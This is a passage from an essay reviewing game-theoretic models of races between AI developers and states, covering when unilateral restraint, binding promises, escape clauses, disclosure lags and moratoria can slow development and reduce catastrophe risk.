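Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together, so nobody's odds change. Because of this, and because the whole of V counts in setting the rule, delay is worthwhile whenever V ≥ r.

In Gan's baseline, there are three laboratories, r is 0.25 percent a month and π is one half. In percent a month, the hurdle for a racing laboratory is

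3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25,

which Gan rounds to 8.3. Under a common rule it is 0.25. If an extra month would reduce the hazard by 5 percent, all three laboratories would gladly delay together, and none would do so alone.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
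| Three laboratories choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row is an input to the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent are again the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would want to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore assumes that laboratories will race this fast. If they do, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses can't be the only reasons, because these add up to a hurdle of only 0.75 percent a month. Competition for the prize has to account for the other 7.5 percent.

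The common rule in the third row almost stops capability research, and finishes in under six years only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. I doubt any government would impose it. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Racing raises risk both because the prize depends on speed and because each laboratory counts only part of the hazard it adds. How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize stops depending on speed, 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because each cause magnifies the other. A laboratory that counts a third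 of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large.

Gan finds that complete openness would remove both causes. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would share the danger and timing of the frontier each was advancing. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too, so this finding falls well short of justifying the release of any particular model.

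### When one laboratory slows down

Suppose that one of the three laboratories binds itself to a lower research share, and the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one laboratory restrained | Risk if all three were restrained | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
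| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan correctly concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Still, restraint by one of three laboratories provides a little under a third of the common rule's benefit, roughly its proportionate share. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent would be a great deal for a single company to achieve, but it would be difficult to persuade one to do it.

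Gan's payoff formula indicates how hard that would be. The table below applies it to the baseline, with payoffs as multiples of B, the business each laboratory keeps if it survives without the prize.

| Situation | Laboratory A | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| A alone adopts the common rule's pace | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three keep to the common rule | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| A races with a 50% research share, and the others keep to the common rule | 2.24 | 0.54 |

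The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two developers. If A slows down alone, it loses about a fifth of its payoff, and each rival's payoff more than doubles. A's chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent because it arrives roughly four years after the others. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because A gains at least 0.65 by breaking it. For the pledge to hold, the expected penalty for breaking it would have to exceed that gain.

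In this example the rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, but they need not. When the laboratories are level and one of them slows slightly, the others slow down too if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B. The multiple is 8 with four laboratories and 15 with five.

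A's restraint raises each rival's chance of winning, and this has two effects. Extra speed usually moves the odds more when a laboratory is closer to an even chance, which encourages it to hurry. But it also has a more valuable position to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to be careful. If p is its chance of winning, the gain from one month's speed, as a proportion of its expected stake, is

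κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

The table shows how this gain changes in a three-laboratory race if A's restraint raises each rival's chance from a third to 40 percent.

| Prize as a multiple of B | Gain from a month's speed when level | Gain after A slows down | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.29% | Speed up |
| 3 | 2.50% | 2.45% | Slow very slightly |
| 9 | 3.75% | 3.52% | Slow |

A larger prize makes the race faster to begin with, but it also makes rivals more likely to follow a laboratory that slows down. So a large prize is not in itself an argument against unilateral restraint. A large number of competitors is a better argument against it, at least in this model, because with four or five competitors the prize must be much larger for rivals to follow.

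### How much weight the figures can bear

Gan's baseline prize is exactly three times B, the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up. At that value, rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint by one laboratory, but under a slightly different assumption about the prize they would speed up or slow down. Nobody has measured the prize, so a real developer can't use the model to predict how rivals will respond.

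The finding that laboratories race faster than they would under a common rule is more robust. If full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe rather than 75 percent, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, which is still nearly seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule then reduces the risk from 25 to about 4 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, however, laboratories would exceed a 50 percent research share even without a contest, because they are impatient and indifferent to rivals' losses.

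If safety research did not continue during a delay, slowing down would only add months spent with dangerous systems, so racing laboratories would not choose to do it and a common rule would not require it.

Each laboratory also has to pick one research share and keep it. Unlike the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), it can't speed up when it sees a rival falling behind or slow down to reward restraint. This matters a good deal here because much of rivals' response to a real commitment would come later, once they had seen whether the company kept it.

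Gan's common rule suits the laboratories as a group, but it doesn't account for customers, who wait longer for better models, or for bystanders. The best pace would be faster if the rule included customers' interests, and slower if it included bystanders'. If the risk of catastrophe is high, I expect bystanders' interests to outweigh customers', but the model doesn't establish that.

### What a lead is worth

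The formal study of AI races largely goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Safety precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the resulting race to the bottom, in which a team that cuts its precautions to improve its chances of winning encourages its competitors to cut theirs.

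In a simple version with two teams, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. Team A's capability is 0.2 higher than B's, and each team gets nothing if the other wins. If A chose a safety level above 0.2, B could win with a safety level above zero. A therefore chooses 0.2 and wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

What would happen if A bound itself to a higher level of safety?

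| A's binding safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | A | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | B | Just under 0.1 | About 90% |
| 0.5 | B | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |

If the leader, team A, makes a modest commitment, disaster becomes more likely because team B wins by cutting its precautions almost to nothing. A strict commitment makes disaster less likely because B can win without cutting so much. Team A loses the race in both cases. This result depends on the faster team always winning, however narrow its lead. In Gan's contest, a small lead only improves the odds of winning, so a small concession doesn't guarantee that a rival wins.

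The teams' attitudes to each other matter too. If each team valued a safe victory by the other half as much as its own, A could raise its safety level to 0.4 before B wanted to overtake. B would get at most 0.2 by winning and 0.2 by letting A win. The chance of disaster would fall to 60 percent without any promise. *Racing to the precipice* concludes that enmity between teams can increase the danger, as can additional teams.

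It also concludes, more surprisingly, that teams' information about each other increases the danger. This is a problem for safety thresholds, which rely on published tests. The public can use a test result to check a promise, but competitors may also be able to use it to work out exactly how much safety they have to give up to overtake. Regulators could reduce this problem by having an auditor see the detailed results and publish only whether the developer has crossed its threshold.

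### How many rivals?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and the risk rises.

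In Gan's model, each additional laboratory brings its own computing power, so the two results are not the same. But Gan also finds that competitors raise the hurdle for delay. With the prize at three times B, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. If each new laboratory also adds a fixed amount of danger, laboratories may devote less of their computing power to capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

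Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a company's rival is going to build AGI anyway, with a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company 100. If the company stays out, it expects to lose 30. If it takes part, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35 percent, but the company has an even chance of a prize of 40 if all goes well. Its expected payoff is

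−35 + 0.65 × 0.5 × 40 = −22.

The company therefore takes part, although it would be better off if neither company did. It could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to slow down alone. Its support for regulation would be partly self-interested, as Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the policy school UChicago Harris, points out in the school's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026).

According to UChicago Harris, the research also shows that if one company convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. This is more encouraging than Gan's result, perhaps because a company in this model can move resources from speed to safety when a rival slows down, whereas Gan holds safety spending fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments, so their work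 doesn't support a general rule that one company's caution will slow its rivals.

A limit on companies' resources does not always help either. In the model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. In a market with few competitors, extra resources may reduce risk because companies can do more safety work alongside their capability research. A cap on computing power could therefore increase risk in such a market.

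### Safety rules that others undo

Companies can respond to a safety measure by speeding up, even if nobody breaks a promise. In Gan's model, when every laboratory's share of computing power for safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

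Better safety techniques have a similar side effect. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. But a safer race is more attractive, so the laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent.

Forcing companies to wait can also go wrong. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies two companies that each want to release first. Suppose both would release after ten months, and a regulator then requires a three-month wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it. If they can't improve their models during the wait, both will announce them after seven months to keep their place in the market. The public gets the models at the same time as before, but with three months' less work on them. A minimum standard of quality avoids this problem because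 announcing early doesn't help a company meet it.

Qi's preprint, which is marked preliminary and incomplete, assumes that models become safer as they become better. That may be true of a product that is dangerous because it is unreliable, but not of a model that is dangerous because it is skilled at biology. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that companies learn nothing during the wait. If outside testers use those three months to find faults, and the company has to repair them before release, the wait could do some good. A threshold should therefore require the developer to show that its safeguards work, not merely to wait.

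A weak safety rule can even make a product less safe than no rule would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen when one company makes a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both companies can invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

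In the simplest version of the model, safety is the only feature that earns revenue. Suppose each company receives 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product. The maker pays the square of the safety it builds in, and the adapter pays the square of what it adds. With no rule, each provides half a unit.

| Rule | Safety from the maker | Safety of the finished product | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
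|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adapter must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Maker must reach 1, adapter must reach 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second rule leads the maker to stop investing, even though the product already exceeds 0.9 without the rule. The maker knows that the adapter will bring the product up to 0.9 however little the maker does. The adapter then has to make the whole investment, and it stays in business only because its profit, though much smaller at 0.09, is still positive.

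With suitable standards for both companies, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise. Each had been investing too little because half the revenue from its work went to the other. The standards commit both to invest more, which neither would have done alone. This example fixes the revenue split, while Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule, and find that the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings.

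The result doesn't carry over directly to a race, because a maker and an adapter gain from each other's safety work and competing laboratories often don't. It does apply to a developer that sells access to its model through other companies. If only those companies have to meet a safety threshold, the developer may leave them to build the safeguards, even where it could do so more cheaply.

### People in an artificial race

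All these predictions come from models in which companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead recruited people online and paired them as rival companies racing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a participant forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The immediate payoff for Unsafe was also higher, at 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100, or the two shared it if they were level.

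A winner who had played Unsafe could still lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, two people who always played Safe would get 59 each. Against an opponent who always played Safe, playing Unsafe in all nine rounds had an expected payoff of about 49. Playing Unsafe just once had an expected payoff of about 103, because it won the whole prize with only about a 7 percent chance of losing everything. With a maximum of 10 percent, even playing Unsafe in all nine rounds had an expected payoff of about 109. A participant who was sure of a safe rival therefore had good reason to play Unsafe at least once.

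Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. People played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which behaved differently from the other two. The direction of the difference is unclear, because people in this group played Unsafe less often according to a caption, but more often according to the regression estimates.

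They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their opponent. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe, after adjusting for the participant's own last move and position in the race. This looks more like matching a rival than taking more risk when the rival is cautious, and it gives some support to the idea that one company's caution could encourage another's.

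The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Two people in the same pair may both play Unsafe for some shared reason, such as an aggressive first round, without one responding to the other. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is also uncertain. Being ahead was associated with safer play in one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis, but the estimate was not statistically significant in the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal.

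An accident in this game harmed only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment also leaves out the shared catastrophe central to Gan's model. Participants couldn't make binding promises either. A more direct test would let one participant in each pair give up the unsafe option before the first round. Researchers could then tell the other participant and see whether they slowed down or took the prize.

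## Fifth question: could the same promise lead to several outcomes?

In the original racing game, each developer races regardless of what it expects the other to do. If the payoff from racing against a pacing rival is 3 instead of 5, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

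A developer that switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were pacing and from 2 to 0 if both were racing, so both situations are equilibria. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability *p*. A expects 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing, so A paces only if *p* is at least two thirds.

A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so gives it a 50 percent chance of pacing, will race even though both would prefer that both pace. Having more rivals makes racing more likely. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil pacing, A will pace only if each rival is at least 90 percent likely to pace.

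A can remove the uncertainty by visibly binding itself to pace. The same promise failed in the original game, but here B gets 4 if it also paces and 3 if it doesn't.

The promise also needs less enforcement here, because A doesn't want to race if B is pacing. A would break its word only for fear that B will race. If racing carries a penalty of *c*, A paces whenever *p* is at least (2 − *c*)/3. A penalty of 1 therefore halves the confidence A needs that B will pace, from 67 to 33 percent. With any penalty above 2, A paces whatever it expects B to do, and B can rely on that.

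An announcement with no penalty is weaker evidence of what A will do, because A has a reason to announce restraint whatever it intends. Even if A plans to race, it gets 3 instead of 2 if B paces.

### Promises that wait for each other

Under the original payoffs, where racing alone yields 5, A's promise to match B is enough to make B pace. But if B is equally cautious and binds itself to do whatever A does, both developers keep their promises whether they both pace or both race. And if each has promised to slow down only after the other does, neither will slow down.

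One solution is to make each promise depend on the other party's signature instead of its conduct. Each developer could agree to pace from 1 March if the other has signed the same agreement by then. A developer that signs gets 4 if the other signs and 2 if the other doesn't, while one that refuses gets 2 either way, so signing never leaves a developer worse off. The agreement still needs a penalty, because after 1 March each developer could gain 1 by racing alone.

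Alternatively, A could pace alone for a short time first. If the payoffs build up evenly over two years, A loses about 0.08 by pacing alone for one month and gains about 1.9 if both pace for the other 23. Trying this is worthwhile if the chance that B will follow and keep pacing is more than about 4 percent. This assumes that a month's lead isn't decisive.

| Commitment | Racing alone pays 5 | Racing alone pays 3 |
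|---|---|---|
| None | Both race | Both pace or both race |
| A paces whatever B does | A paces, B races | Both pace |
| A matches B, and B chooses first | Both pace | Both pace |
| Each matches the other | Both pace or both race | Both pace or both race |
| Both sign an enforceable pact with a common start date | Both pace | Both pace |

Matching also depends on reading the rival's actions correctly. If A has a 2 percent chance each month of mistaking B's pacing for racing, it has a 38 percent chance of making this mistake at least once in two years. If A had promised to race forever after one apparent breach, the mistake would start a race that nobody wanted. A smaller response, such as resuming one project, gives B time to show that A was wrong.

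### Promising a response to every path

A typical safety threshold covers the expected course of events, in which a model crosses a line and the developer pauses. It may not specify what the developer will do if rivals continue anyway. In the coordination game, a rival that guesses wrong about this can start a race.

Economists' account of government promises had a similar gap. Bassetto (2005), in *Equilibrium and government commitment*, objects to the standard assumption that a government with full commitment can fix its action before anyone else moves. Often it can only fix how it will respond. He takes this distinction from Schelling and argues that a complete policy must specify a feasible response to everything the public might do, including things the government expects never to happen.

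One of his examples concerns a tax on savings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each household can turn savings of 100 into 200, and that a 10 percent tax on the proceeds would pay for public spending of 20 per household. The government promises both the tax rate and the spending. But if nobody saves, there is nothing to tax, and the government can't provide the spending no matter how firmly it has committed itself.

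Whether this matters depends on what the money is for. If the spending doesn't affect how much people value their savings, the government can fix the tax rate and let the spending fall. A household would then want to save even if nobody else did, so an economy without savings can't be an equilibrium. But suppose the money pays for police, without whom people can't safely enjoy their savings. If nobody else saves, there will be no money for police, so saving is pointless. No strategy the government commits to can rule out this bad equilibrium.

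The best equilibrium is the same whether the government fixes its action or its response. But if it fixes its response, it may be unable to guarantee that outcome.

AI developers could face the same difficulty. Suppose they promise to fund independent safety tests with a levy on their sales to hospitals, and hospitals will buy only if the tests take place. If hospitals doubt the promise, sales collapse, the levy raises nothing and there are no tests. A larger penalty for breach wouldn't help, because there would still be no money for the tests. A guarantor who agreed to cover any shortfall would help. If hospitals trusted the guarantee, they would keep buying and the guarantor would pay nothing.

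Bassetto proposes a similar remedy for government debt. In his numerical example, a government that owes 0.5 can rule out a self-fulfilling slump by committing to the right strategy. If it owes 1, every strategy still allows a worse equilibrium, in which people work less because they expect high taxes or a default. Securities that pay the government when output falls would rule out that equilibrium. He concludes that a government needs institutions to constrain it if a suitable strategy exists, and new policy instruments if none does.

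### How much commitment is enough?

In Bassetto's model, the government never breaks its word. Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, suppose instead that the government can depart from its announced response if it accepts a fixed loss. They ask how large that loss must be to leave only one equilibrium.

For each outcome the government wants to prevent, the first step is to find the response that is least painful for the government but would still make people unwilling to bring that outcome about. The hardest outcome to prevent determines how much commitment the government needs. In the coordination game, A can prevent mutual racing only by being ready to pace against a racing B, which would lower A's payoff from 2 to 0. The commitment needed is therefore 2, the same as the penalty calculated earlier.

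When people and governments can adjust their choices by small amounts, the answer is often close to zero. Barthélemy and Mengus apply this to bank rescues. Banks that expect help keep too little cash, and once they run short, the government's best policy is to give them roughly the help they expected. Expectations of many different levels of help can therefore be self-fulfilling.

Suppose banks expect help worth 60 and have kept just enough cash to manage with it. If the government has committed to giving 59, each bank will be slightly short and wish it had kept more. So banks can't be right to expect 60. The same argument rules out 59, 58 and every other positive amount, as long as the government always gives slightly less than banks expect. It never has to refuse help altogether, so it needs very little commitment to make the policy believable.

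Developers could try something similar with speed. Suppose A and B each like to match the other's speed, so that any common speed from 30 to 50 is an equilibrium. If A binds itself to go 1 percent slower than B, down to a minimum of 30, then the only equilibrium left is for both to go at 30. Whatever speed B chooses, A gives up almost nothing by keeping this commitment.

This extends the result beyond its proof, which covers one government and many small private parties. AI development often moves in large steps, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, and Barthélemy and Mengus find that large steps generally require a substantial commitment. They warn that imperfect information, fixed costs and repeated dealings may also undo the result. Even when a small commitment leaves a single equilibrium, that equilibrium can be worse than the one a stronger commitment would achieve.

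### When discretion or an escape clause creates the bad outcome

The coordination game has two equilibria because of the developers' own payoffs. In other cases, the second equilibrium exists only because someone in authority will adapt to whatever people do.

King and Wolman (2004), in *Monetary Discretion, Pricing Complementarity and Dynamic Multiple Equilibria*, study an economy in which half the firms set new prices each period and keep them for two periods. A central bank with discretion looks at the prices firms set last period and supplies enough money to support them. If other firms raise their prices sharply today, a firm can expect more money and higher costs tomorrow, so it raises its own price sharply too. If the others raise theirs only a little, so does this firm. The economy can therefore settle into either low or high inflation, both above the best level.

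If the bank instead keeps the money supply fixed, a firm's best price in this model doesn't depend on other firms' prices. The firms had a reason to copy each other's prices only because the bank would accommodate them. King and Wolman expect the same problem wherever a policymaker can't commit and people's choices today create conditions that policy will respond to.

AI regulation could create such conditions. Suppose firms must decide whether to build products on a new model before a regulator has finished testing it. A firm that adopts the model gains 2 if the model stays on the market and loses 3 if the regulator withdraws it. The regulator would withdraw a dangerous model if few firms used it, but not if more than half depended on it, because withdrawal would be too disruptive. Each firm then adopts the model if it expects the others to, largely regardless of how dangerous the model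 is. A binding rule to withdraw any model that fails the test, however many firms use it, removes the equilibrium in which every firm adopts a dangerous model.

Dupor (1999), in *Keynesian Conundrum*, examines an economy in which increasing returns to scale produce several equilibria. He finds that a well-meaning government without commitment can guarantee a single equilibrium only by choosing one that is worse for people than another available one.

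Escape clauses can also create a second equilibrium. Consider a government that has fixed its exchange rate but may devalue in an emergency. Let *i* be the devaluation, *e* the devaluation that people expect, and *k* the pressure on employment. The government's loss is

L = ½(k + e − i)² + ½i².

If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which harms employment unless the government devalues. The government's gain from devaluing by the best amount is ¼(*k* + *e*)², where *e* is the expected devaluation. If *k* is 2 and people expect the exchange rate to hold, the gain is 1. If they expect a devaluation of 2, the gain is 4 and the best devaluation is 2, as they expected.

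| Penalty for using the clause | If people expect the rate to hold | If people expect a devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The government devalues anyway | It devalues |
| 3 | It keeps the rate, for a loss of 2 | It devalues, for a loss of 7 |
| 5 | It keeps the rate | It keeps the rate anyway |

With a penalty of 3, the government will use the clause if people fear that it will. A penalty of 5 prevents this but still lets the government use the clause in a real emergency. If *k* rose to 6, for instance, devaluing would be worth about 9.

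An escape clause that frees a developer from its promise when a rival is dangerous, like the one Karnofsky suggests, carries the same risk. In the coordination game, A's unconditional promise to pace leaves B with no reason to race. If A adds a clause that frees it whenever B races, mutual racing becomes an equilibrium again. The clause would be useful in the original game, because without it A would have to keep pacing while B collected 5. A clause that applies if a test is faulty is safer in both games, since B can't make the test faulty just by expecting A to use the clause.

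### When each firm can respond to the other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Each firm sees how far the other has got. A firm's capability is its total past progress.

A safety line marks the highest capability that society can handle safely. It moves forward at a constant speed, *g*, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or behind the line. If that firm crosses it, both firms face a hazard that may increase with its distance past the line. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the firm pauses beyond the line, the hazard lasts until the line catches up, because the dangerous model still exists.

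Each firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. A firm gains when it advances and loses when its rival does, but both gain if they advance equally. Development has no direct cost in the model, so the firms' only reason to slow down is the hazard.

The hazard can change as the firms advance, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line exactly as valuable as it is under the changing hazard. They compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

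The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth in profit that each firm gets if both race instead of both keeping to the safety line. When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, the firms do better if both race than if both pace. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. A leader whose rival is sure to race can gain a short period of safety by slowing down until the rival catches up, but it gives up its own extra growth meanwhile. It will slow down only if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff.

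As an invented example, suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 49 percent (α = 0.4) and lowers its rival's by 26 percent (β = 0.3). Assume also that the safety line moves at half of full speed.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie on the line is not |
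| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 20% a year | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not |

In these equilibria, firms respond only to the current position. If firms can also respond to each other's past conduct, the conclusion for a low hazard also requires that they discount the future heavily enough. Under that condition, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome from a tie on the line.

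The middle region resembles the coordination game, but it arises in a different way. Suppose the hazard beyond the line is a constant 10 percent a year, the firms start level on the line, and they discount future profits at 25 percent a year. If each had to choose one speed and keep it forever, the model's payoff formula would give these values, as multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
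|---|---|---|
| Firm paces forever | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Firm races forever | 10.0 | 4.0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival can see the firm speed up and respond at once, the firm can't get the 10. It has to choose between pacing together for 5 and racing together for 4. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can then sustain pacing if both agree to pace until either one races, and to race forever after that. For hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff, this works exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

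No outsider has to enforce the rule. The threat to race is believable because a firm whose rival is racing gets 4 by racing too and only 2.2 by pacing. For the same reason, the firms can get stuck in a race. If one firm bound itself to pace forever whatever happened, it would give up the threat that restrains its rival, which could then race alone for 10. In this setting, a developer should bind itself to respond to its rival's behavior rather than promise to pace unconditionally.

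Fudenberg and Koh also calculate what happens when a leader slows down in a race. In their example, the leader starts on the safety line, slightly ahead of its rival. It slows to the speed of the line until the rival catches up, then starts racing again because the rival never stopped. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That is a loss of about 1.5 percent, while two level firms in the same example would gain 16 percent by pacing together instead of racing. So a fairly small reward for slowing first could be enough to persuade the leader to do it, at least where the hazard is close to the upper cutoff, as it is here.

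Pacing may be impossible if the firms are already far beyond the line. They would have to wait a long time for the line to catch up, losing growth while still facing the hazard. The leader then keeps racing, even under the strategy that supports pacing elsewhere. A promise that could have worked early may therefore fail later, even though neither firm's preferences have changed.

Research that moves the safety line forward faster makes pacing easier to sustain, because developers give up less by keeping to the line. Research that makes it less dangerous to be beyond the line makes pacing harder to sustain, much as safer techniques speed up the race in Gan's model. But even if the line moves almost at full speed, the racing equilibrium remains when the hazard increases steadily with distance beyond it.

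### What a hidden lead does

So far the firms have been able to see each other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race during the lag before its rival notices. When the rival responds, the firm is ahead by the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*, and it keeps that lead if both then race at full speed. If the safety line moves at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), a one-year lag gives the firm a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress.

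Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is possible at any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. The table applies this condition to the invented figures above, with a constant hazard.

| Hazard beyond the line | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 4 months |
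| 8% a year | 12 months |
| 10% a year | 22 months |
| 15% a year | 4.6 years |
| 20% a year | Any |

A six-month lag would thus rule out pacing at a hazard of 6 percent but not at 8 percent. These figures depend on the invented profits and discount rate, so real companies can't use them to decide how quickly to disclose their models. But they show that a company that doesn't intend to slow down alone might still gain from a binding promise to disclose its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest it could do this through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

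The model has two firms, and the safety line moves at the same speed however much they spend on safety research. Both firms know exactly where the line is, which no real developer does. If they disagreed about its position, each might see the other's honest pacing as a breach. The firms also care only about their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they counted harm to others.

### States that might agree to a moratorium

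In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about states. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant areas). Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be.

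They find four strategic "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, the cost of a catastrophe is so high that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race because they fear the other's advantage more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the coordination game.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

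A simplified version with two evenly matched states shows how the Trust world arises. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, and that a racing state always beats a pausing one. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so if the other state pauses, it prefers to pause too when *C* is greater than about 2.3. But if the other state races, pausing gives up the chance of winning without preventing the catastrophe, so it races too. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 because the loser shares some of the benefits, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium once *C* exceeds about 1.3. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a moratorium easier to sustain.

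Their model differs most from Fudenberg and Koh's in how it treats the trailing party. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower that hurries to catch up with a pacing leader adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the most advanced system. Once the two firms are level, they can pace together. In the Subversion world, the state behind cuts corners and may win, so its attempt to catch up is the main threat to everyone. Someone who sees a lagging developer speed up during a rival's pause therefore needs to know whether that developer intends to stop when it draws level.

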